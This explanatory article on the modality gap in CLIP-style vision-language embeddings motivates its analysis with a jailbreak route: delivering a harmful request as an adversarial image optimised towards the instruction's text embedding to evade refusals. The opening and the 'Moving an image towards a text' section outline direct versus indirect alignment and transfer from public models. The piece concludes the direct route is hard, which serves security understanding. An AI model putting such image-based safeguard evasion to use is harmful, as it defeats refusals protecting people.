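# The gap between text and image embeddings, and why it is hard to align an image directly with a harmful instruction

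## How a model compares a picture with a sentence

Vision-language models are machine-learning systems that work with pictures and text together, for instance to caption a photograph or answer a question about a chart. Many of them turn both kinds of input, or modalities, into lists of numbers called embeddings. Each embedding is a point in a space of many dimensions, so a computer can compare two embeddings by how close together they are.

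The best-known system of this sort is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP places pictures and sentences in one space, which raises a security worry. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but if a picture can occupy the same point as a sentence, perhaps someone could avoid the refusal by delivering the request as a picture. This is harder than the shared space makes it look, partly because of what CLIP's training rewards.

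### Two encoders and one space

CLIP consists of two neural networks that share no weights: an image encoder, which takes in pixels, and a text encoder, which takes in words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, for the text. For images they tried both an older convolutional design and the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

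Each network produces a vector of its own size. A final matrix, which CLIP learns in training, maps that vector into a space with the same number of dimensions for images and text. CLIP then divides the result by its length, so every embedding has length one. A whole picture becomes a single vector of this kind, as does a whole sentence of up to 76 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Vectors of length one all lie on the surface of a sphere, so they differ only in direction. The standard measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposite. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product $x \cdot y$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The squared straight-line distance between $x$ and $y$ is $2(1 - x \cdot y)$,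 so a higher cosine always means a shorter distance.

### The contrastive loss

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Radford and colleagues had first tried to make a network predict the exact words that accompany each image. Their Transformer learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a much simpler model that predicted the words without their order. They then switched to an easier task, picking out which text as a whole belongs to which image. This made training four times more efficient than it had been with the simpler model.

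The task works on batches. CLIP embeds $N$ images and their $N$ captions, computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, and adjusts both encoders so that the $N$ true pairs score higher than the $N^2 - N$ false ones. As Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) define it in *Mind the Gap*, the loss for matching images to captions is

$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i/\tau}}{e^{x_i \cdot y_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{x_i \cdot y_N/\tau}}$$

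Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is the embedding of its own caption, and $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the embeddings of all the captions in the batch, including the right one. The temperature $\tau$ (tau) is a positive number that divides every similarity. The exponential function turns the scaled similarities into positive weights, and the fraction $p_i$ is the right caption's share of the total weight. One can read that share as the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption. The negative logarithm of this probability is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{T \to I}$, does the same for matching captions to images, with the sum in the denominator running over images. The contrastive loss is the average of the two losses.

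The temperature determines how much a small difference in similarity counts. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) describes the effect of a low temperature as "winner-takes-all", because it magnifies slight leads until one caption has nearly all the probability. CLIP learns its temperature during training. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, and it fell to 0.01, the minimum they had set because multiplying the similarities by more than 100 made training unstable.

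Suppose that a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with a wrong one. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{\exp(0.30/\tau)}{\exp(0.15/\tau)} = \exp\left(\frac{0.15}{\tau}\right)$$

With $\tau = 1$ this ratio is about 1.16, which is almost no preference for the right caption. At the starting value of 0.07 it is about 8.5, and at 0.01 it is $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million.

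A lead of that size keeps the loss low even in a very large batch. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each picture was compared with 32,767 wrong captions as well as the right one. If all the wrong captions had a similarity of 0.15, the right one would still get 99% of the probability, and the picture's loss would be about 0.01. An untrained model that guessed evenly among the captions would have a loss of about 10.4. Since the loss cannot go below zero, moving the picture closer to its caption could reduce it by at most another 0.01.

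Yet the picture and its own caption are far apart in absolute terms. A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, against 81 degrees for the wrong caption. The loss depends only on the differences between similarities. Adding the same amount to every similarity multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels out, so a picture that scored 0.95 with its own caption and 0.80 with the wrong ones would have exactly the same loss.

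In real batches, some wrong captions nearly fit the image. A wrong caption at 0.29 would trail the right one by only 2.7 to one, so the loss still pushes the encoders hard to widen the margin. They can do this by moving the wrong caption away from the image as well as by bringing the right one nearer.

### What counts as a high score

A cosine similarity of 0.30 is typical of a good match. *LAION-400M* (2021), an open collection of image-text pairs from the web, excludes every pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, a threshold chosen by looking at examples. *Modest-Align* (2025) measured the pairs in four widely used datasets and found scores concentrated around 30 after division by a temperature of 0.01, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30.

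CLIP's cosine similarity between an image and a caption generally runs from roughly zero to roughly 0.4, according to a footnote in *CLIPScore* (2021) that *Faster Diffusion* (2023) reproduces. *CLIPScore*, which uses this similarity to grade image captions, reported no negative value in any of four collections. It multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread the grades over the range from zero to one.

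Similarity scores for matching and mismatched pairs are closer together when all the pictures and texts cover a narrow subject. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) compared generated pictures of road-building accidents with written descriptions. Matching pairs had an average score of 0.249, 22,200 mismatched pairs averaged 0.178, and the two groups overlapped considerably. Every picture and text concerned construction safety, so even a wrong description partly fitted the picture. At CLIP's temperature, the difference between those averages would still favour the right description by more than a thousand to one.

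A cosine of 0.30 is still well above chance. In 512 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine within 0.09 of zero about 95% of the time. But the number is useful mainly for ranking. *LAION-5B* (2022), which describes a larger successor to the LAION collection, notes that CLIP's training used the cosine only as an input to the matching probability. It also cites examples in which a malicious description of a picture scored higher than a benign one.

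People also use CLIP by ranking sentences. To classify a photograph, a user writes each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", embeds all the sentences and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. That sentence only has to be nearer to the photograph than the other candidates are. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of its 1.28 million training examples.

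*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) calls contrastive training with two encoders the dominant approach to learning general-purpose visual features. The newer SigLIP family also uses separate encoders, but its loss classifies each image-text pair on its own as a match or not, instead of comparing all the captions in a batch.

### How a language model takes in an image

CLIP alone can only score image-text pairs. A chatbot that discusses pictures is a multimodal language model, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, an early open model with a simple version of this design. In LLaVA, CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. A connector, which is a single matrix, converts each of them into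 a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. The language model takes these vectors and the user's text as input and writes its answer one token at a time. Liu and colleagues first trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. They left the image encoder unchanged throughout.

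LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder. The language model converts the user's words into embeddings with its own table, and it receives the picture as patch features from around the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, before the step that maps a picture into the space it shares with captions. LLaVA never computes a cosine between the picture and a sentence. Moving a picture closer to a sentence in CLIP's space may not change the features that the language model receives, and even if it does, the language model may not treat the change as equivalent to the sentence.

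Later models have the same basic design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an image encoder from the SigLIP family, which the developers trained further, and a two-layer connector that merges each block of four neighbouring features into one. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the previous Qwen generation, the resulting vectors enter the language model's context like any other token embedding, and that the developers trained the encoder, connector and language model jointly after an initial CLIP-style stage. Such joint training can change the geometry that the encoder learned from the contrastive loss.

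Some recent models do not start from a separately pretrained image encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models still do, but that Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model and that others have no encoder. For Google's Gemma 4 family, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists image encoders for every size except the 12-billion-parameter version. That version feeds raw image patches to the language model through a light linear layer, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card. In their experiments, Brown and colleagues found that an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one for the same total compute. Results about CLIP's space therefore apply most directly to models that inherit a CLIP-style encoder. Most models do for now, though the task does not seem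 to require it.

### Moving an image towards a text

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model mistakes it for something else. In a harmless example from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) slightly changed a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado, and a captioning model described it as a pencil drawing of a sports car. They distinguish an untargeted goal, where any wrong answer will do, from a targeted one, where the answer must match a text chosen beforehand. Making an image stand for an instruction is a demanding targeted goal.

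The attacker's method also depends on their access to the model. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects its output. One who can only send inputs to a commercial chatbot and read the replies has to optimise the image on a public model such as CLIP and rely on transfer, which means the altered image has the same effect on the chatbot even though it was optimised on a different model.

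Zhao and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the target embedding that the attacker tries to bring the altered image's embedding close to. In direct alignment, the target is the embedding of the chosen text, so one embedding comes from the image encoder and the other from the text encoder. In indirect alignment, the attacker first obtains another image that expresses the text, for instance from an image generator. The target is that image's embedding, so both embeddings come from the image encoder.

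Aligning an image directly with a harmful instruction requires no intermediate picture, but it depends on an image and a sentence at the same location in the shared space having the same meaning. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and Naparstek, 2026) notes that in almost all existing models the image embeddings lie well apart from the text embeddings, a separation called the modality gap. The contrastive loss is close to its minimum even when a picture is 73 degrees away from its own caption. An instruction is also an odd target in a space built from captions, because it tells someone to do something and may not describe anything a camera could record.

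Although text and images share a space in CLIP, it is hard to make an image stand for a harmful instruction by moving it towards that instruction's embedding. It could be difficult to move the image close enough. A chatbot could also fail to respond to the image as it would to the written words, even if the image reaches the right place in CLIP's space.

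## What measurements of trained models show

Researchers usually measure the modality gap by comparing averages. They average the embeddings of many images, average the embeddings of the matching captions, and subtract the text average from the image average. For $n$ images with embeddings $x_i$ and captions with embeddings $y_i$, this gives the gap vector

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

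Liang and colleagues proposed this measure and found that the gap vector in CLIP has a length of 0.82 on 5,000 pairs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs. A length of zero would mean that the two averages coincide. The maximum length is 2, which would require every image to be at one point of the sphere and every caption at the opposite point.

### How far apart images and captions are

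Multiplying out the square of the length connects it to cosine similarity:

$$\|\Delta\|^2 = s_{II} + s_{TT} - 2\,s_{IT}$$

Here $s_{II}$ is the average similarity between two random images in the collection, $s_{TT}$ between two random captions, and $s_{IT}$ between a random image and a random caption. The square of 0.82 is 0.67, so two items of the same kind are more similar than an image and a caption by about 0.34 on average.

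Even when an image and a text match in content, the gap between their embeddings remains. A sentence about a bus is typically closer to a sentence about a sandwich than to a photograph of the bus. In *I can't believe there's no images!*, Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (about 75 degrees) between a COCO image and its own caption, and 0.35 (about 70 degrees) between two unrelated captions.

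The gap does little harm when CLIP ranks captions for an image, because all the candidates are text, but it matters a great deal when a search covers both images and text. In *Fill the Gap*, Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025) pooled 2,500 COCO images with their 2,500 captions and searched the pool with each item in turn. With CLIP, the first item of the other kind appeared, on average, at rank 732 in one direction of search and at rank 2,474 in the other, where nearly everything of the query's own kind came first. When the query was an image, its caption almost never appeared in the top 20.

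Aligning an image directly with a harmful instruction requires an image embedding in the region of the space that text embeddings occupy. Ordinary images have embeddings outside that region, even when a sentence describes them exactly.

### The common offset and the residual mismatch

The gap vector depends only on the average image embedding and the average text embedding, so it doesn't show which caption belongs to which image. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that the gap vector would be zero if images and captions filled the same region, even if every image were far from its own caption.

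A short calculation separates the two kinds of distance. The difference between an image and its caption is $x_i - y_i$, and the average of these differences is $\Delta$. As with any set of vectors, the mean squared length equals the squared length of the mean plus the variance around it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - y_i\|^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|(x_i - y_i) - \Delta\|^2$$

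The left side is the mean squared distance between an image and its caption. It equals $2(1 - \bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity of the true pairs. The last term is the residual mismatch, the part of the difference that varies from pair to pair.

With an average similarity of 0.26, the mean squared distance between an image and its caption is $2(1 - 0.26) = 1.48$. The gap vector accounts for $0.82^2$, or 0.67, of this. The remaining 0.81 or so, slightly more than half of the total, is residual mismatch. Without the gap vector, an image and its caption would still be about 0.90 apart, which is more than the gap vector's length of 0.82.

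The split is approximate because the 0.26 and the 0.82 come from different studies, and Gu and colleagues used a larger version of CLIP than the one that appears to have produced the 0.82. However, their own measurements give almost the same split. They report that the mean difference between text and image embeddings has a length of 0.8, which would make the offset 0.64 and the residual 0.84.

Shuffling the captions so that every image had a wrong one would not change either average, so the gap vector would stay the same. Everything that distinguishes a right caption from a wrong one is therefore in the residual term. Shifting an image embedding by exactly the gap vector would place it among the text embeddings, but not at any particular one. Gu and colleagues found that shifting the captions by the mean difference raised the average similarity of true pairs from 0.26 to 0.62, still well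 short of 1.

Part of the residual comes from details that captions leave out. Gu and colleagues note that image embeddings reflect details such as lighting, background and camera position, which captions rarely mention. They also found that when the subject changes from a dog to a cat, the text embedding moves in a fairly consistent direction across examples, while the image embedding moves more erratically.

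Categories also seem to be arranged differently in image embeddings than in text embeddings. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the image embeddings and, separately, the text embeddings for each category in several image collections. For each category, they then ranked the other categories by closeness and counted how often the image and text rankings put two of them in opposite orders. Identical rankings would score 0, reversed rankings 1, and unrelated rankings about 0.5. CLIP scored 0.34 on a collection with ten categories and about 0.50 on collections with a hundred. SigLIP scored about 0.50 on all of them.

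A constant offset cannot cause such disagreement, because moving all the texts together does not change the distances between them. The score may exaggerate the problem, since it gives a swap between two distant categories the same weight as a swap between the two nearest. Even so, it suggests that no single shift would make the images and texts match.

All these figures describe photographs and captions that belong together. For an instruction that no photograph matches, the residual mismatch is probably larger.

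### Larger, newer and medical encoders

More training data has not closed the gap. Schrodi and colleagues measured models trained on four unfiltered pools of web data. The smallest pool had up to 12.8 million image-text pairs, and each of the others was ten times larger than the one before. On COCO, the length of the gap vector was 0.73 for the smallest pool, then 0.77, 0.90 and 0.88 as the pools grew.

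Comparing lengths across models can mislead, however. If one model spreads its embeddings over the whole sphere and another crowds them into a small part of it, the same length is a much larger separation in the crowded model. Schrodi and colleagues therefore also use a relative measure,

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{D_{\text{pair}}}{D_{\text{pair}} + D_{\text{within}}}$$

where $D_{\text{pair}}$ is the average distance between an image and its own caption, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two items of the same modality. A value above 0.5 means that true pairs are further apart than random items of the same kind. The four pools gave 0.53, 0.54, 0.60 and 0.59.

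Encoder size has a less straightforward effect. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained all 30 combinations of five image encoders (10 million to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 million to 145 million) from scratch. They measured the mean squared distance between true pairs on COCO, which is the left side of the decomposition above.

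A larger text encoder increased the distance between text and image embeddings, though less so when the image encoder was also large. A larger image encoder increased the distance when the text encoder was small but reduced it when the text encoder was among the largest. The extra distance could lower accuracy. With a mid-sized image encoder, replacing a 37-million-parameter text encoder with a 145-million-parameter one lowered average zero-shot performance (on tasks without further training) from 38.4% to 37.6% across three training runs.

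A greater distance between true pairs does not show that a larger text encoder lengthens the gap vector, because that distance includes both the offset and the residual mismatch, and either could have grown. Char and colleagues also found that larger text encoders spread the embeddings more evenly over the sphere, which lowers $s_{II}$ and $s_{TT}$ and on its own would shorten the gap vector. They trained on at most about 11 million pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million, and warn that the loss of accuracy could shrink or disappear with more data.

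A different kind of text encoder seems to reduce the separation. LLM2CLIP replaces CLIP's text encoder with a language model already trained to recognise captions of the same image, then trains the image encoder to match it. In the mixed search by Role and colleagues, the highest-ranked items of the other kind had average ranks of 96 and 133 on COCO with LLM2CLIP, far better than with CLIP. SigLIP, at 1,061 and 2,500, did no better than CLIP. On a second collection, with pairs taken from the web, an image search with LLM2CLIP found the right caption in the top 20 for 58% of images. On COCO it did so for only 8%, so a substantial separation remains. The language model is much larger than CLIP's text encoder and has also had its own earlier training, so it is unclear from this comparison whether size or training made the difference.

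Medical images show how much such measurements depend on the data. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, compared CLIP and SigLIP with two encoders trained on medical material, BioMedCLIP and MedSigLIP. They measured the length of the average embedding in each collection. The square of that length is $s_{II}$, the average similarity between two random images:

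| Images | CLIP | SigLIP | BioMedCLIP | MedSigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Skin lesions | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Retinas | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

CLIP gives almost all chest X-rays nearly the same embedding, while MedSigLIP spreads them about as widely as CLIP spreads everyday photographs. BioMedCLIP's spread is closer to that of the general encoders, and it spreads skin lesion images slightly less than they do. Restrepo and colleagues also report that both medical encoders have a smaller gap between images and text than the general encoders on all eight datasets tested, although they show this in plots and do not list the lengths of the gap vectors.

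The figure of 0.82 is therefore specific to CLIP on COCO. The same encoder can give a very different number on a collection where all the images look alike and all the texts are similar.

### Which dimensions carry the offset

Schrodi and colleagues compared the average value in each dimension for images and for captions. Most of the averages were nearly the same, so the offset lies mainly in the few dimensions where they differed sharply. In CLIP, two of these dimensions were enough to separate the COCO images from the captions without error. Each dimension with a large difference varied widely within one modality and hardly at all within the other.

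The gap vector between text and image embeddings lies surprisingly close to a few of the model's coordinate axes. Any gap vector gives a single direction that separates the two groups, but the contrastive loss alone doesn't explain why that direction is near these axes, because rotating the whole space would leave every cosine similarity unchanged.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, looked at what individual dimensions respond to. They treat each dimension $d$ as a learned feature and give it a score,

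$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|x_i^{(d)}|}{|x_i^{(d)}| + |y_i^{(d)}|}$$

which is the image's share of the combined response, averaged over more than 10,000 pairs. They class features more than one standard deviation above the average score as image-dominant, those more than one standard deviation below it as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal.

One image-dominant feature responded most strongly to pictures with repeating patterns. Another responded to watery blue scenes, although the sentences that activated it most were about snow and winter. Among the text-dominant features, one responded to sentences about couples hugging and cuddling, but the images that activated it most had little in common except the colour red. Another responded to sentences expressing strong emotion, with words such as "terrifying", and its top images had no clear pattern. Features like this last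 one make it hard to represent abstract language with a picture, because no particular visual content reliably activates them.

The division between image-dominant and text-dominant features is far from clean, however. Yan and colleagues set groups of features to zero and trained a simple classifier on the rest. Removing the image-dominant features lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing the same number of random features lowered it to 75.7%. Removing the text-dominant features lowered accuracy on text from 71.3% to 68.3%, while removing a random set lowered it to 69.3%. Most of each loss therefore came from having fewer features of any kind.

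The group sizes are also doubtful. Yan and colleagues describe cross-modal features as the majority, but their removal test lists only 44, compared with 426 image-dominant and 554 text-dominant features. Their rule could produce those counts only if almost every feature lay very close to one standard deviation from the average. The examples are good evidence that some features favour one modality, but the counts are weak evidence of how many do.

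### Whether similarities between images can be trusted

The contrastive loss never compares one image with another. Several researchers have concluded that similarities between CLIP's image embeddings are unreliable. This would be a problem for indirect alignment, which moves one image's embedding towards another's.

The theoretical argument starts from a single caption, such as "cat". Many images can be equally similar to it, and on an ordinary sphere they form a circle around it. Two of those images could be next to each other or on opposite sides of the circle without changing their similarity to the caption, so the loss doesn't seem to constrain the distance between them.

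Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that training compares each image with a great many captions. Take a space with $d$ dimensions and $d$ captions whose embeddings are linearly independent, and let these embeddings be the rows of a matrix $Y$. The similarities of an image $x$ to those captions form the list $s = Yx$, so

$$x = Y^{-1}s$$

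An image's similarities to the captions determine its position, and therefore its similarity to any other image. This assumes the captions are fixed, although training moves them too. Herzog and Wang acknowledge this and offer a second derivation without that assumption. Even if the similarities between images are fully determined, they could still be a poor measure of what the images have in common, so the experiments matter more than the derivations.

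Earlier work had found that CLIP did surprisingly badly at retrieving pictures of cats and dogs when the query was another picture. When Herzog and Wang repeated the test, CLIP scored 99.3 out of 100 with a text query and 87.1 with an image query. They then tried DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone and so, unlike CLIP, compare images with each other during training. These scored lower than CLIP, at 81.8 and 84.3. The more likely explanation for CLIP's lower score with image queries is that a photograph is an ambiguous query. A picture of a cat on a sofa resembles pictures of other cats, but also a picture of a dog on a sofa.

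They found the same when they compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2, a later version whose training includes an image-only task. The two models had almost identical similarity distributions. In image-to-image retrieval over 13 collections, SigLIP averaged 57.2 and SigLIP 2 averaged 58.6, a modest gain.

CLIP performs worse than SigLIP. When Herzog and Wang classified images by their similarity to the average of 16 labelled examples per category, SigLIP reached 82.5%, DINOv2 78.2% and CLIP 73.5%. In retrieval, DINOv3 averaged 70.8 and the larger of two CLIP models 53.7. The models were trained on different data, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of the loss, but they show that training on image-text pairs alone can produce image embeddings that compete with those of a strong image-only model.

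Herzog and Wang also improved retrieval by discarding information. They kept only the directions along which the names of ImageNet categories vary most, which raised the larger CLIP model's average from 53.7 to 61.3. SigLIP 2, whose training included image-only training, gained a similar amount, from 58.6 to 64.4, so the benefit is not limited to models that lack such training. The same step lowered CLIP's score by 2.3 points when the task was to match driving scenes by weather. The similarity between two CLIP image embeddings therefore seems meaningful, but it mixes the main subject with setting and style. Herzog and Wang do not claim to have ruled out every kind of misalignment, and they tested only retrieval and classification from a few examples.

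### Cause and consequence

Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 contrastive models and found a weak tendency for models with a larger gap to be slightly better at matching captions to images and at naming objects. But performance was more strongly related to other factors, such as model size, and such a factor could increase both the gap and performance.

They then compared only models that had learned from the same dataset. A smaller gap now went with better performance in seven of ten comparisons when they used the relative measure, and in six of ten when they used the length of the gap vector. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, since each dataset had only 7 to 20 models. The sign of the correlation depends on which models one compares, so we cannot tell from measurements of this kind whether the gap does any harm.

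Measurements of trained models cannot establish what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it partly to the cone effect, the tendency of a neural network to map all its inputs into a narrow region even before training. Schrodi and colleagues attribute it mainly to information imbalance, meaning that a picture contains much more than its caption mentions. Either cause could leave a trained model with image and caption embeddings in separate regions, offset by 0.82.

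## What the mathematics says about why the gap arises

The embeddings from CLIP's two encoders lie in separate regions even before training, when the weights are random. A theory of the modality gap has to explain why they start apart and why the contrastive loss leaves them apart, even though it pulls each image's embedding towards that of its caption.

### How an untrained network produces a cone

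A simple layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, $\phi(t) = \max(t, 0)$, which replaces negative entries with zero. Before training, the weights and biases are random numbers.

Such a layer tends to make any two inputs more alike. If two vectors are at right angles and there is no bias, a large random matrix leaves them nearly at right angles, because the products of their matching entries are positive about as often as negative and roughly cancel. ReLU then sets the negative entries to zero. Only the entries that were positive in both vectors, about a quarter of them, still contribute to the dot product, and each contribution is positive. In a wide layer, the cosine similarity rises from 0 to about $1/\pi$, or 0.32. A bias raises it further,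 because it adds the same vector to both inputs.

Liang and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their layer has $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, and its weights $W$ and biases $b$ are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d_{\text{out}}$. For any two fixed inputs $u$ and $v$ whose lengths have the ratio $r$,

$$\cos\big(\phi(Wu + b),\, \phi(Wv + b)\big) > \cos(u, v)$$

with probability at least $1 - O(1/d_{\text{out}})$, provided that $\cos(u, v) < 2/(r + 1/r)$. In words, the layer almost always increases the similarity, and exceptions become rarer as the layer gets wider. The condition excludes pairs that already point in nearly the same direction but differ in length. When the lengths are equal, the bound is 1, so the theorem covers any two different directions.

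The proof also implies that, for inputs of length one, a wide layer turns a similarity of $c$ into at least about $(1 + c)/2$. The outputs again have a length close to one, so the same bound applies at the next layer. Each layer therefore cuts the difference between the similarity and 1 by at least about half. Two inputs at right angles would have a similarity of at least about 0.5 after one layer, 0.75 after two and 0.97 after five.

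A deep untrained network therefore maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, which is called the cone effect. Liang and colleagues gave COCO images to an untrained ResNet, a type of convolutional network, and found an average similarity of 0.99 between two embeddings. In untrained transformers, the average was 0.72 for images and 0.67 for captions. The theorem covers only plain ReLU layers, so the evidence for transformers is these measurements. Random noise also gave the ResNet an average above 0.99, so the cone does not depend on meaningful data. It does depend on the nonlinearity, since simple networks without one showed little cone effect, while a two-layer network with a sigmoid, another common nonlinear function, reached 0.99.

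Training widens the cones but does not remove them. The average similarity was 0.56 in a ResNet trained on ImageNet, 0.47 in CLIP's trained image encoder and 0.51 in its text encoder.

A second theorem explains why two networks have different cones. Let $h$ be one entry of a layer's output for a random input, and let $\Theta$ stand for all the random weights and biases. The variance of $h$ has two parts:

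$$\text{Var}[h] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}[h \mid \Theta]\big] + \text{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[h \mid \Theta]\big]$$

The first part is the variation between inputs to one network. The second is the variation of a network's average output from one random set of weights to another. Under mild assumptions,

$$\frac{\text{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[h \mid \Theta]\big]}{\text{Var}[h]} \geq \beta$$

where $\beta$ is close to the average cosine similarity of the previous layer's outputs. If that similarity is 0.99, about 99% or more of the variation comes from the random weights. Two pictures given to one network produce nearly the same output, while one picture given to two networks produces very different outputs.

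Liang and colleagues initialised one architecture 25 times and gave every copy the same data. The embeddings formed 25 distinct clusters. CLIP's two encoders would therefore start with separate embeddings even if both processed images. The gap vector had a length of 1.19 in an untrained CLIP model and 0.82 in the trained one.

### Attraction and repulsion during training

The loss is lowest when every image has the same embedding as its caption, which leaves no gap. Chowers and colleagues point out that many other arrangements also have almost no loss, and that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, can end at one of them.

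Their analysis uses the probabilities that the contrastive loss computes. Let $Q^x(k,i)$ be the share of image $k$'s probability that goes to caption $i$, and $Q^y(k,i)$ the share of caption $i$'s probability that goes to image $k$. If training could move the embeddings freely, a step of gradient descent would move caption $i$ in the direction

$$(x_i - y_i) - \sum_{k} w_k\,(x_k - y_i), \qquad w_k = \frac{Q^x(k,i) + Q^y(k,i)}{2}$$

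The first term pulls the caption towards its own image. The sum pushes it away from all the images, and most strongly from those the model matches with it. Once the model matches the caption to its own image with near certainty, the two terms cancel and the caption stops moving.

The repulsion weights add up to $(1 + S_i)/2$, where $S_i = \sum_k Q^x(k,i)$ is the total probability that caption $i$ receives from all the images. Each image's probabilities sum to 1, so $S_i$ averages 1 over the captions. A caption that fits many images has an $S_i$ above 1.

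Now suppose that the images form one tight cluster and the captions another, far away. From any caption, all the images lie in nearly the same direction, along the gap vector $\Delta$. Replacing each difference with $\Delta$ turns the step into

$$\Delta - \frac{1 + S_i}{2}\,\Delta = \frac{1 - S_i}{2}\,\Delta$$

A caption moves away from the images if its $S_i$ is above 1 and towards them if it is below 1. Because $S_i$ averages 1, these movements cancel, and the cluster of captions as a whole gets no closer to the images.

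The first theorem of Chowers and colleagues identifies the captions that move each way. With $\mu_y$ as the average caption embedding,

$$S_i \approx 1 + \frac{2}{\tau}\,\Delta \cdot (y_i - \mu_y)$$

A caption slightly nearer to the images than average is nearer to all of them, so it receives too much probability and training moves it away. Captions slightly further away than average are moved closer, and the images are corrected in the same way. Training therefore first removes the variation along the gap vector, until all the captions share one coordinate in that direction and all the images share another.

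A second theorem covers what happens next. Let every image have the coordinate $a$ along some direction and every caption the coordinate $b$. The theorem also assumes that the two tables of probabilities are doubly stochastic from this point on, which means that every row and every column adds up to 1. Each image's probabilities add up to 1 by definition, but the total that each caption receives need not. It does when, for example, every image gives nearly all its probability to its own caption. Then $S_i = 1$, and the step along the chosen direction is

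$$\frac{1 - S_i}{2}\,(a - b) = 0$$

Attraction and repulsion cancel exactly, so training leaves the separation $a - b$ unchanged. In the remaining directions, training can still bring each image and its caption together. After training, every image differs from its caption by the same vector, which is orthogonal to all the differences between images and between captions.

This orthogonality nearly holds in trained models. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy, 2024) measured the cosine between the gap vector and the differences between pairs of image embeddings, using CLIP on COCO. The cosine averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

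The assumptions fit real training less well. The first theorem assumes that the clusters are much smaller than the distance between them. Chowers and colleagues report that 50 random initialisations of CLIP met this condition, but the figures from Liang and colleagues suggest that it holds less well. With an average similarity of 0.72, a typical untrained image embedding lies $\sqrt{1 - 0.72} \approx 0.53$ from the average image embedding, nearly half the length of the gap vector. The second theorem assumes a balance that simulations approached only late in training. Its proof identifies the arrangement with the lowest loss for a fixed separation, but doesn't show that gradient descent must reach it.

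The second theorem also predicts that images are much closer to their captions than they are in CLIP. If it described CLIP exactly, with a gap of 0.82, every image would have a cosine of $1 - 0.82^2/2 \approx 0.66$ with its own caption, and there would be no residual mismatch. The measured average cosine is 0.26. The theorem plausibly explains the common offset, but something else must account for the residual mismatch.

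### Dimensional collapse

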